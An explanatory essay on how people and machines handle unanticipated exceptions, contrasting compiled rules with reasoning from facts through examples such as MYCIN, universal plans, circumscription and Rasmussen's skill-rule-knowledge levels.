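# From Routine Rules to Deliberation: How People and Machines Handle Unanticipated Exceptions

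## What separates following compiled rules from reasoning from facts?

Most competent behaviour, in people and machines, relies on responses that somebody prepared in advance. A driver brakes at a red light without working out what would happen otherwise. A thermostat turns the heating on at a temperature the householder chose months ago. Such responses work as long as the situation resembles the ones their makers had in mind. Occasionally a case comes up that nobody prepared for, and an agent (any person or machine that chooses actions) must notice that the prepared response does not fit, stop it, and work out what to do from what it knows about the world.

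Artificial intelligence researchers have written about following compiled rules and reasoning from facts since the late 1950s. The difference began to matter in practice in the 1980s, when companies sold tools for building expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying many stored rules. These systems often did very well on ordinary cases and very badly on cases that differed slightly. Psychologists study the same change from habit to thought in people, and accident investigators study cases where it came too late.

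### A tank with two valves

Suppose a controller has to keep the pressure in a gas tank below a safe limit. Its only rule is to open valve A if the pressure is high. An engineer derived that rule from a few facts.

1. Gas enters the tank at 5 units a minute.
2. Two valves, A and B, drain the tank. Each lets out 8 units a minute when it is open and its outlet is clear, and nothing otherwise.
3. The pressure rises while more gas enters than leaves, and falls while more leaves than enters.
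4. The pressure must stay below the limit.
5. Gas from A goes to a recovery vessel and gas from B goes to waste, so A is preferable when either would do.

Each minute, the amount of gas in the tank changes by the inflow minus the outflows through valves A and B. With both valves shut, the change is +5. With A open, it is 5 − 8 = −3, and the pressure falls. Opening B instead would also give −3 but would waste the gas. The engineer works this out once and stores the result without the derivation.

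Then debris blocks A's outlet. The pressure climbs until it meets the rule's condition, and valve A opens, but the change is still 5 − 0 − 0 = +5. The rule doesn't detect the failure because it contains only a condition and an action, with no check on whether the action worked. All five facts still hold, however, and combined with the information that A is blocked, they lead to a different conclusion. A lets out nothing and B lets out 8, so B should be opened.

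Someone reasoning from the facts can even work out that something has changed without being told. If A were open and clear, and the inflow were 5, the gas would be dropping by 3 units a minute. It is not dropping, so either A is draining nothing or more gas is coming in than usual. If the inflow has doubled to 10 and A is working, the gas rises by 2 units a minute with A alone open and falls by 6 with both valves open. Opening B is therefore right under either explanation, and checking how fast the pressure is climbing will show which one is correct.

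The controller's rule is a *compiled rule*, which is a stored link from a recognised situation to an action or conclusion that an agent can use without working out again why it is right. The term comes from programming, where a compiler turns readable source code into fast machine code. A *fact* here is a general statement about how the world is or what somebody wants, and it does not by itself specify an action. *Reasoning from facts* means working out what to do from such statements. *Deliberation* is the slower, explicit kind of reasoning, in which an agent compares possible explanations or actions before acting, as in deciding whether the outlet is blocked or the inflow has doubled.

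An *exception* is a case in which the applicable rule gives a bad result or no result, and it is *unanticipated* if nobody provided for it. Some exceptions are easy to detect. If the cable to the pressure gauge comes loose, the controller has no reading to match against its rule and can stop with an error message. The blocked outlet is a *silent exception*, one that produces no error signal, because the rule still matches and fires.

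### Speed, direction, range and change

Following a compiled rule is much faster than reasoning from facts. The rule requires one comparison, whereas someone reasoning from facts has to find out which facts matter and in what order to combine them. This is trivial with five facts but hard with thousands. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who argued for most of his career that machines should reason from facts in formal logic, concedes in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990) that programs with general logical deduction commonly generated many useless conclusions before they reached the one they needed. Designers therefore restricted the inference so that programs would run fast and deduce only the kinds of conclusions the designers anticipated. McCarthy expected this to become unnecessary once researchers found better ways of controlling general inference.

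Because of this restriction, programs of this kind mostly use a conditional in one direction, from the "if" to the "then". Logic also permits inferring that the "if" is false when the "then" is false (the contrapositive), and the diagnosis of the tank depended on this step. An open, clear valve would make the pressure fall, and the pressure is not falling, so the valve is not both open and clear. The rule "if the pressure is high, open A" does not support that diagnosis. If a working controller has left A shut, the rule implies at most that the controller has not detected high pressure, which is a fact about the controller and not the tank.

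Facts can also serve purposes other than the one they were written down for. From the five statements about the tank, a maintenance crew can work out how long both valves can stay shut (12 minutes, if there is room for 60 more units). A planner can work out that A alone could not cope with a second supply line of the same size, since 10 exceeds 8. Neither conclusion can be drawn from the rule. McCarthy's explanation is that the logical consequences of facts are available to any program that can draw them, so whoever supplies a fact need not understand much about how the receiver works or what it will do with the fact.

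The same property should make facts easier to change. In 1959 McCarthy proposed a program, the "advice taker", whose behaviour people could improve merely by making statements to it. Telling such a program about a third valve takes one sentence. In a program built from rules, somebody must find and rewrite every rule that the new valve affects, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery". In the 1980s, rules proved hard to add or alter one at a time, at least in large collections, contrary to what advocates of rule-based systems had claimed. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, point out that rules interact through the conditions they share, and that the order of the conditions often encodes a strategy that nobody wrote down, so a small change can have effects that are hard to detect.

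A program that stores facts is still limited if it can draw only some of their consequences. McCarthy's example is sterilising a container. A sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heating a can kills any bacterium in it. Both statements are easy to write in Prolog, a programming language that finds answers by searching through if-then clauses of a restricted form. McCarthy's program lists two bacteria in each of two cans and records that the first can is hot. It correctly answers that the first can is sterile and the second is not, but it does so by checking the bacteria one by one. A program of this sort for sterilising a can would kill each bacterium individually.

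Full first-order logic, which can reason about "all" and "any", can prove that a hot can is sterile without a list of the bacteria in it. Anything in a hot can is hot, and a hot bacterium is dead, so any bacterium in the can is dead. The argument assumes nothing about which bacterium it is, so it holds for all of them, and the can is sterile. Prolog relies on a list, but nobody can list the bacteria in a real can. Prolog can also give a wrong answer when entries are missing. If the entries that place two bacteria in the unheated can are deleted, the program will report that can as sterile. The difference between following rules and reasoning from facts therefore depends partly on the form in which people write knowledge down and partly on what the program can do with it.

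### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The standard example of a rule-based program used outside its intended domain is MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The physician answered its questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected organisms and sites of infection, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and the program then recommended a course of antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched the information in the database, the program carried out the action. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and on a par with specialists in bacterial diseases.

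If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but McCarthy adds that the patient would most likely be dead of cholera long before that. Cholera can kill within hours by draining the body of water and salts, so a physician replaces the fluid first.

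According to McCarthy, MYCIN's rules can refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness, death, doctors or hospitals. No chain of such rules can therefore lead to the conclusion that the patient will die before the treatment works. A reasoner would reach that conclusion in two or three steps from a few facts about fluid loss, how long antibiotics take and the purpose of treatment, which is to keep the patient alive.

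MYCIN failed differently when given an unfamiliar organism. Physicians came to understand Legionnaires' disease and its bacterium only after MYCIN was finished, and the program returned "unrecognized response" when given the name of a new bacterium. That reply is a nuisance, but it leads the physician to look elsewhere, whereas the cholera advice looks exactly like good advice. McCarthy called systems "brittle" if they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers contemplated and usually did not recognise their own limitations. *Brittleness* has since come to mean a system's tendency to fail badly just outside the cases for which people designed or trained it.

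The case is limited evidence. A single demonstration doesn't show how often MYCIN failed, cholera was outside the program's intended use, and no hospital had put it into regular use. McCarthy himself thought that MYCIN did reasonably well if the user had common sense, and a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treating. On this view, the physician checked whether the rules applied. But some of the specialists McCarthy consulted considered MYCIN fit only for experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its competence.

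William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, found the same gap when he tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. One of its rules forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey gives the reasons: the drug settles in growing bones, it permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. The program contained none of these reasons, so it could not explain the rule to a student or work out that a child with a deadly infection might be better off taking the drug despite the damage to their teeth. Clancey observes that an expert can depart from a rule in an unusual case because the expert can reason about the rule's justification.

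Clancey calls MYCIN's rules "compiled" because someone could, with effort, expand them into smaller reasoning steps, although for the most part nobody had deliberately composed them from such steps. When physicians were asked to justify rules they trusted, they were often slow and tentative, and sometimes had no answer. A rule of this kind may work for years without anyone being able to say what conditions it depends on.

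### What compilation gains and loses

Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, arranges kinds of knowledge on a scale from fully declarative to fully compiled, according to how each relates to the agent's basic objective of acting successfully. Compilation moves knowledge along that scale into more efficient forms that lead to the same behaviour, or approximately the same.

The tank example shows where "approximately" comes in. Combining the first three facts gives "opening A, when its outlet is clear, makes the pressure fall", which is still a fact but is easier to use. Adding the goal and the preference for recovered gas gives "when the pressure is high and A's outlet is clear, the best action is to open A". This sentence omits what B does and how fast the pressure will drop. No sensor detects whether the outlet is clear, but it nearly always is, so the engineer drops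 that condition and replaces "high" with a number on the gauge. The controller now only needs to compare a reading with a threshold. It does what the full reasoning would recommend except when the outlet is blocked, which is a silent exception because the engineer dropped the condition that covered it.

Furcy (1999), summarising a 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, describes the far end of the scale as agents whose rules match their conditions directly against sensory input. According to the summary, complex conditions take up storage and time to match, so a designer may give up some accuracy for speed. The designer may also let a rough rule fire as a default, which a more precise rule overrides if time permits. Some programs, such as those built on Soar, an architecture for problem-solving programs, compile the results of their own reasoning into new rules.

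A worked example in *In Defense of Compilation* (Keller, 1990) shows how much speed compilation can add and what assumptions it requires. A device has six components, one of which is faulty, and a technician finds it by measuring the signal at successive points. A general diagnostic program would choose where to measure next after each reading. An engineer can instead work out the whole sequence of measurements once and store it as a decision tree, assuming that there is a single fault, that faults lie upstream of their effects and that no fault masks another. The tree needs three measurements on average. If the engineer also assumes that two of the components never fail, some measurements become unnecessary and the average drops to 2.25. Assuming that a third component is sound reduces it to 1.66.

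The shorter trees cover four and three components. If a component assumed to be working fails, the technician will follow the branches as usual and blame one that works. Keller attributes the trees' efficiency to these restrictive assumptions and acknowledges that the results become suspect when the assumptions do not hold. Compiling also has to save more work over many diagnoses than it takes, and it will not if the assumptions fail too often.

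A compiled rule is useful partly because it ignores some conditions, so keeping the condition about the outlet would also have had a drawback. If the controller may open A only after confirming that the outlet is clear, and no sensor can confirm it, A stays shut and the tank is worse off than with the crude rule. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, makes this point about a successor to MYCIN. If a rule of thumb is replaced by the exact conditions under which it is sound, the program needs more information before it can act and no longer applies the rule in situations where it might have helped.

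### The dispute over deep knowledge

In the early 1980s many researchers concluded that expert systems needed "deep" knowledge, meaning a model of how the body or the device works, from which a program could derive rules as needed. Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1999), in *Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving*, a reprint of work from that period, partly agree. They describe most expert systems of the time as collections of pattern-to-action rules without a deep understanding of their field. But in 1982 they had also argued that fixing this need not require a deep model at run time. They held that one can use the underlying medical knowledge to build a diagnostic structure that already includes everything relevant, so that it solves all the diagnostic problems in its scope efficiently and generally without going back to the model.

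Their own illustration is MDX, which *Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information Retrieval* (Chandrasekaran, 1983) describes as a hierarchy of small specialists. One establishes that there is a disease, another that it is a liver disease, and others look for jaundice or hepatitis. When a specialist rules out its own condition, the program skips every specialist beneath it. A separate program handles the patient's data. Suppose a rule of the liver specialist calls for considering hepatitis after exposure to anaesthetics, but the record mentions only major surgery. A flat list of rules would miss the connection, but the data program supplies it because it contains the general knowledge that surgery suggests anaesthetics. Some failures that look like a lack of deep understanding are therefore failures of organisation, and better-organised compiled knowledge repairs them.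 Chandrasekaran's group later wrote a compiler that turns a description of how a household buzzer works into a program for diagnosing its faults.

The weak point is the phrase "in its scope", because whoever compiles the structure fixes its scope at that time by deciding which relations are relevant. In the late 1970s, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been to California's San Joaquin Valley fell ill with meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus that lives in the valley's soil. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A diagnostic structure that takes travel to the valley as the sign of exposure would lead away from the right diagnosis. A physician with a model of how the infection spreads can see that the wind brought the fungus to the patients. Someone can add wind to the structure afterwards, but nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might need adding.

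Randall Davis, a researcher on diagnosis from device models, similarly objected to compiling diagnostic rules for machines. According to Keller, Davis thought the attempt "largely futile" because working out all possible diagnoses beforehand is feasible only in trivial cases. Keller replied that one should compile rules only for recurring faults, and keep the model they came from to diagnose the rest.

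This is a sensible settlement, and Keravnou and Washbrook reach much the same conclusion about expert systems. Methods for routine cases break down on exceptional ones, and methods for exceptional cases are wasteful on routine ones, so a program needs both. This assumes that something can tell the two kinds of case apart. Keravnou and Washbrook imagine a program that manages breast cancer patients, one of whom responds well to radiotherapy and then develops lung cancer. The program may go on giving correct advice about breast cancer while the patient needs a different program. Chandrasekaran and Mittal were probably right about cases within a compiled structure's scope, and MYCIN's scores support their view. But the structure doesn't indicate where its scope ends unless someone has compiled that in too.

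### Neural policies and language models

A neural policy is a trained network that turns an agent's inputs, such as camera images or gauge readings, directly into actions. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs are good on the training cases, without anyone writing rules or deriving them from statements about the world. The policy still counts as compiled because, when it acts, it applies a stored mapping from situation to action and does not rederive why the action is right. A network trained on the tank only while A's outlet was clear has had no chance to learn what to do when A is open and the pressure keeps climbing. It will still output some action, because a plain network of this kind gives an output for every input and has no equivalent of "unrecognized response". Unless the designer adds a way to detect exceptions, the network will not signal them.

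Language models are harder to classify. They are networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and in that sense every word they produce comes from a compiled mapping. Yet a model given a short description of the tank and the debris can write a derivation that ends with opening B. The new fact changes its behaviour without retraining, which is close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. But a model can also give a familiar answer because a question looks familiar, and a fluent explanation does not show whether it did that or reasoned from the facts. Changing the facts is a better test. If the model is told that debris has blocked B's outlet as well and still recommends opening B, it was not reasoning from the facts it had.

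## Why can exceptions not all be written into the rules beforehand?

MYCIN's programmers could have corrected its cholera advice by adding a rule about replacing fluids. Programmers can repair any exception this way once they know about it. In small, closed worlds, enough repairs can cover every situation, so an agent using the rules would never have to deliberate. Elsewhere, a few dozen conditions combine into more situations than anyone can examine, and nobody can finish listing the conditions in the first place. Researchers have found good ways to handle the many combinations, but they still can't complete the list of conditions.

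### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) considers what a program must know to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and the rowlocks that hold them must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat must not leak. However long the list becomes, someone can always add another requirement. Nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work, and this is called the *qualification problem*. A very long list is also impractical, because a rower who had to check every item would rarely set out.

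McCarthy illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. If the questioner excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. The solver also objects to the intended solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. Each sentence added to the puzzle excludes one possibility and leaves the rest, yet most people understand the puzzle without them.

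In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) give several reasons why the developers of a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot cannot foresee every situation it will face. People will invent new things after the machine goes into service, and owners will use it in places the developers don't know. Developers also leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and attackers look for whatever the developers overlooked.

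Even with very general rules, developers still have to anticipate exceptions when they define the terms in those rules. Marron and colleagues suggest building in rules such as getting away from danger, or slowing down when the machine cannot make sense of what is happening. These rules need separate definitions to classify sensor readings as "danger" or "not understood". A car with a rule to get away from danger will turn back from a tsunami only if its definition of danger covers a wall of water on the road.

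### Preparing for every situation

Suppose somebody did manage to list every condition that matters, and each is either true or false. With *n* independent conditions there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible situations. For the gas tank, the conditions might be whether outlet A is clear, whether outlet B is clear and whether the inflow is normal, which makes eight situations. Ten conditions make 1,024 situations. Thirty make 1,073,741,824, and an engineer who spent one second on each would need 34 years.

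*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed having a computer do this work in advance. A classical planning program takes a starting situation and a goal and produces a sequence of actions, which may be useless if something interferes halfway through. A *universal plan* starts from the goal alone and specifies a reaction to each situation that might arise on the way. The robot repeatedly observes its situation and takes the action the plan gives for it. If a baby knocks over the blocks the robot is stacking, the plan already contains a response.

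Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would generally be too large to build. He compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. If a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and its plan decides only whether to act, the plan must give a yes or a no for each of 2<sup>n</sup> situations, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> possible plans. That is 256 plans for three sensors and over four billion for five.

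The plan can be built as a circuit of *g* gates, each combining two signals into one. There are 16 types of gate. Each gate input and the circuit's single output can connect to any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors, so there are at most 16<sup>g</sup>(g + n)<sup>2g+1</sup> circuits of that size. For there to be as many circuits as plans, *g* has to grow almost as fast as 2<sup>n</sup>. By this count, a typical plan for 30 sensors needs about 20 million gates, and one for 60 sensors needs about 10 million billion.

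Ginsberg also doubted that the positions of the blocks were enough to decide what to do about the baby. A person whose first block keeps disappearing might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg accepted that designers can prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and even the vaguely likely ones, but objected to trying to prepare for everything.

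### Small plans for many situations

Ginsberg's count applies to a plan picked at random from all possible plans, but useful plans are not random. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because a camera can produce so many different images. Images have regularities that make the task far smaller, and most practical activity has such regularities too.

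Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in one day that copies any stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, although its decision-making circuit has only 152 gates.

Blockhead does this by ignoring almost everything in the scene. A separate visual system keeps markers on a few points. One marks the block to copy next, another marks a block elsewhere with the same letter, and a third marks the top of any pile on that block. If there is a pile, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the matching block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack and moves on to the next letter. Blockhead treats every block in the pile the same way, so its circuit needs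 no gates to tell them apart.

The visual system does much of the processing here, and in the demonstration it read the blocks' positions from the program's data, not from a picture. It also stores the locations of its markers, whereas a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on the current sensor readings. But Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, found that universal plans can also be made much smaller by using variables, so that one rule can apply to any block in a given role. With *N* blocks there are about *N*<sup>N</sup> situations, but the size of the plans grew only in proportion to *N*<sup>3</sup>. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies the number of situations by about 10<sup>16</sup> and the size of the plan by eight.

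Some tasks are too irregular for this. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) asked whether a universal plan can be both small and fast and still reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. A plan is small and fast if its size and its time per decision grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They built planning problems whose starting situations encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle has *n* switches and a list of demands such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The goal is reachable only if some setting of the switches meets every demand, and reaching it takes at most 8*n*<sup>3</sup> + 2*n* steps.

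Anyone with a small, fast universal plan for these problems could solve any such puzzle quickly by running the plan for that many steps. That would contradict a conjecture most complexity theorists accept, that the "polynomial hierarchy" (a ranking of problems by difficulty) does not collapse. Clever encoding, including Schoppers's variables, cannot avoid this result, but the result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical tasks are easier.

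Jonsson and Bäckström also show that the difficulty disappears if the designer gives up either requirement. A gigantic table can supply every answer quickly. A small program can instead find a shortest plan from the current situation, take its first step, and repeat the process, however long that takes. This program is an ordinary planner that works out what to do from a description of the actions and the goal. A designer who wants full coverage of such problems without the gigantic table therefore has to let the machine deliberate.

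By the end of 1989 the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as stored reactions that save time but take up more space, and considered either extreme of this trade-off undesirable. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from stores of earlier planning results that cover only some. How much to store remained in dispute. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, thought the vast majority of any agent's activity was routine, and compiled goals into circuits that react within a fixed time. If none of a circuit's conditions holds, the circuit outputs an error action to alert the programmer. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time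 AI Systems*, expected such preparation to fail in complex domains and built a system that could reason while acting.

None of these savings helps with a condition that nobody thought of. The plans in Schoppers's 1987 paper contain reactions for "anticipated situations". Blockhead can handle 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements of blocks, but if someone glued a block to the table, no gate in its circuit would detect the glue, and the program would presumably keep trying to move the block. Chapman acknowledged that Pengi, an earlier program with the same design, could not detect certain kinds of novel situation.

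### Birds, penguins and abnormality

If nobody can list all the exceptions, a rule can at least leave room for them, as people constantly do. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a part of the 1984 paper on expert systems, McCarthy describes someone who knows that a friend has a car and thinks of asking for a ride. The person drops the idea on learning that the car is being repaired, then takes it up again on learning that the car will be ready in half an hour. Ordinary logic cannot reproduce this because it is *monotonic*, meaning that whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added. Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* if new facts can overturn earlier conclusions.

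McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, is a formal way of assuming that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. For example, a program might have a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something has the property "prevents the use of the boat". If the program's facts don't imply that any such obstacle exists, it tentatively assumes there is none. McCarthy later gave rules a general condition of this kind, called abnormality, which works as follows for birds.

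1. A bird that is not abnormal can fly: bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → flies(x).
2. Tweety is a bird.

Ordinary logic does not settle whether Tweety can fly, because Tweety might be abnormal. Circumscription keeps the set of abnormal things as small as the statements allow, while leaving open which animals fly. These statements don't require anything to be abnormal, so the set is empty and Tweety can fly.

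3. Penguins cannot fly.
4. Tweety is a penguin.

Now Tweety cannot fly, and statement 1 implies that a bird that cannot fly is abnormal. The smallest set of abnormal things therefore contains Tweety, and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. Statement 1 did not have to be edited, and handling ostriches would take only another statement or two.

The additions can still interact. An author who expects exceptions to the exceptions might write statement 3 as "a penguin cannot fly unless it is abnormal for a penguin". Tweety could then be an abnormal bird that cannot fly or an abnormal penguin that can. Each option involves one abnormality, so the program has no basis for choosing between them until the author adds that penguins are abnormal birds.

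A more serious limitation is that somebody or something must notice the exception. If Tweety has a broken wing and the program has no information about it, the program will conclude that Tweety can fly. Between people, this risk is reduced by the convention that a person mentions unusual circumstances that matter to a request. *Common Sense Reasoning* describes a customer who orders a bird cage. If the cage has no top and the customer refuses to pay, a judge would side with the customer. If it has a top and the customer refuses to pay full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge would side with the builder, since the customer should have mentioned the penguin. The convention does not help with exceptions that nobody is obliged to report, such as debris in a pipe.

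Measurements can partly make up for missing reports. If the tank's controller stores the statement "opening A makes the pressure fall unless something is wrong", a reading that keeps rising after A opens implies that something is wrong, even if nobody has thought of debris. McCarthy recommends similar caution about the boat. In a puzzle, one can accept that there is no bridge and no leak, but on a real river bank these are hypotheses, and a program might look for further facts before acting on them.

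### Whether real rules have exceptions

*The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a rule with legitimate exceptions is only part of the real rule. In its example, a person who has resolved to eat no cookies comes across what are supposedly the best cookies in the state. If eating them seems legitimate, the person must have some criteria for deciding which exceptions are legitimate, and the real rule is "no cookies" combined with those criteria. By the same reasoning, "birds can fly" was never the real rule about birds. The post advises anyone who meets a legitimate exception to discard the old rule at once and adopt one that accounts for the new case.

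This is good advice for someone with a weakness for cookies, because it forces them to say what the exception depends on. It gives much less support to the proposal that a complete rule set could replace deliberation. The person's criteria may rest on judgement that they cannot put into words, and a rule such as "no cookies unless I judge the case to be special" requires deliberation in every doubtful case. To make a machine follow the rule, someone would have to spell out that judgement as conditions, which raises the qualification problem again. The rule is also improved only after the exception has occurred, which is too late to help a cholera patient.

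A simple rule may be better to use even when somebody can write out the fuller one, and the post itself recommends keeping rules simple. Suppose a technician uses the shortest of Keller's decision trees, which averages 1.66 measurements, and starts again with the full tree, which averages three, whenever the diagnosis proves wrong. If the diagnosis is wrong in a proportion *p* of cases, the average is 1.66 + 3*p*, which is less than three as long as *p* is below about 45%. A rule can therefore be wrong quite often and still save work, provided that the technician notices its mistakes and they do no other harm.

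### Learning from very large amounts of data

Training a neural network on a very large number of cases also prepares responses in advance, without anyone having to list the conditions. The network can learn regularities that people cannot articulate and apply them to situations that were not in its training data. Ginsberg's count is therefore no more decisive against a trained network than against Blockhead.

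Jonsson and Bäckström's result still applies to a network of moderate size that maps each situation to an action in a single pass, because the result covers any small, fast mechanism, however it was produced. The limit may not apply to a language model that deliberates by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, because it can spend more time on a hard case.

How far more data reduces the number of unanticipated cases depends on whether the world stays the same. Suppose driving involves a fixed set of ten million kinds of rare event, each happening on one trip in a billion and together affecting about 1% of trips. The chance that a given kind is missing from a record of *M* trips is about e<sup>−M/1,000,000,000</sup>. After 100 million trips, about 90% of the kinds are still missing, and 0.9% of future trips will involve one of them. That share falls to 0.37% after a billion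 trips and to about one trip in two million after ten billion. In this imaginary world, enough data nearly eliminates the problem if the network learns the right response from the few examples it gets.

The calculation assumes a fixed list of events with constant frequencies. But as Marron and colleagues point out, people keep inventing things, and attackers search for whatever the developers missed. If new kinds of event affect one trip in 10,000 before the next round of training, at least that share of trips will involve something unfamiliar, however much older data the network has learned from. The network may still respond well to some of these events. For example, a network that has learned to stop for large objects in the road may also stop for a type of vehicle invented after its developers collected the data, but they cannot test it on that vehicle until somebody builds one.

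## How do people move from routine to deliberation?

*Routine* is the behaviour that compiled rules and habits produce while a situation stays within their range. Someone who meets a case that nobody prepared for has to leave routine. The *switch* is when control passes from routine to deliberation, and later back. Psychologists broadly agree that people rely on stored responses when they can, but disagree about what ends that reliance and how much experts deliberate afterwards.

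### Three ways to read a flowmeter

Jens Rasmussen, who studied control-room operators and electronics technicians at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, published an influential description of the move from routine to deliberation in 1983. It divides human performance into three levels. At the skill level, people make practised movements smoothly and without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle, and usually cannot describe how they do it. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and follow a stored procedure, which they can generally report. Skills and rules are both compiled. At the knowledge level, people have no procedure that fits, so they state the goal explicitly and reason from facts, using a mental model of how the system behaves to work out a plan.

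Rasmussen also saw that an operator can take the same instrument reading as a signal, a sign or a symbol. A signal is a quantity to track, a sign is a cue for a stored action, and a symbol stands for a property of the system that the operator can reason about. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a post on a software engineer's blog, gives everyday examples of each. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a signal, a red traffic light is a sign, and an error log that an engineer has to puzzle out is a symbol.

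Rasmussen's own example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. Suppose its scale runs from 0 to 10 and the operator has to hold the flow at 5. The reading serves as a signal while the operator nudges the valve to correct small drifts around 5. It becomes a sign when the operator uses it to apply a rule. If the valve is open and the reading is well away from 5, the rule is to adjust the flow. If the valve is closed, the reading should be 0, and the rule for any other reading is to recalibrate the meter.

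Now the valve is closed and the needle is at 1. The operator recalibrates the meter, and the needle returns to 1. The rule still matches, and following it would mean recalibrating again. Instead, the operator starts to treat the reading as evidence that liquid is passing through the meter, which a closed valve should prevent. If the meter is upstream of the valve, either the valve is not sealing or liquid is escaping from the pipe between the two. Checking downstream will help distinguish these explanations, because any liquid arriving there must have passed through the valve.

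When an operator treats the reading "1 with the valve closed" as a sign, it leads only to an action. Rasmussen argued that signs can select or modify stored rules but cannot be used to produce a new rule or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. When the operator treats the same reading as a symbol, it refers to flow, and the operator can combine that fact with others about valves and pipes. People therefore move from routine to deliberation when they start treating a sign as a symbol. The display's design does not determine whether they do, because the same dial can serve as a signal, a sign or a symbol, depending on what the operator expects and intends.

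Operators can fail to move from rules to deliberation even in an emergency. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water while one of the level gauges read high. An operator later told Congress that he had taken the high reading to mean there was too much water. He had interpreted the gauge using emergency procedures that covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. The crew worked hard but kept searching for a rule. A colleague testified that they had been trying to decide which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

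Once people start reasoning about a system, they tend to move between its purpose and its parts. Rasmussen found this in transcripts of technicians talking through their fault-finding. Technicians reason from purpose to parts to work out what the system should be doing. If a valve is there to stop the flow, for example, the meter should read 0. They reason in the other direction to explain a fault, because faults begin in physical parts. A worn seal, for instance, lets liquid past, which moves the needle. This is demanding because people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at a time, and they seldom go back to try a second line of reasoning.

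Rasmussen's levels categorise behaviour but do not predict how soon a particular operator will switch between them. He thought this acceptable because his aim was to help designers foresee what kind of behaviour a control panel would prompt.

### Trying more rules first

The British psychologist James Reason used Rasmussen's levels to explain human error. *Performance levels and error types* (Reason, 1990) links each level to a type of error. Skill-based slips and lapses are failures to carry out an intention, as when an operator means to close the valve but turns the handle next to it. An operator who recalibrates an accurate meter makes a rule-based mistake, and one who reasons about the pipe and wrongly concludes that it has burst makes a knowledge-based mistake.

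In this model, a person who notices a problem first looks for a familiar pattern and applies the rule that goes with it. If the problem persists, the person tries the same rule again or tries another. Only after these attempts fail does the person reason from a model of the system, and they stop as soon as they recognize something familiar.

Some of this persistence is sensible. Suppose that 99 out of 100 non-zero readings with the valve closed come from a drifting meter and one comes from a leak. Recalibration fixes drift 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, and never fixes a leak. After one failed attempt, the odds of drift to leak are 0.99 × 0.05 to 0.01, so the probability of drift is still about 83%. After two failures it is about 20%, so a second attempt is reasonable but a third probably is not.

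People can easily keep following a rule after it has stopped fitting the situation. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a set of teaching materials, reproduces Reason's list of ways people misapply good rules. The list includes "rule strength", which depends on how often a rule has worked before, and "first exceptions", the first cases in which a reliable rule turns out to be wrong. In a first exception, the person has no earlier failure to warn them. The more often a rule has worked, the more evidence people need to doubt it.

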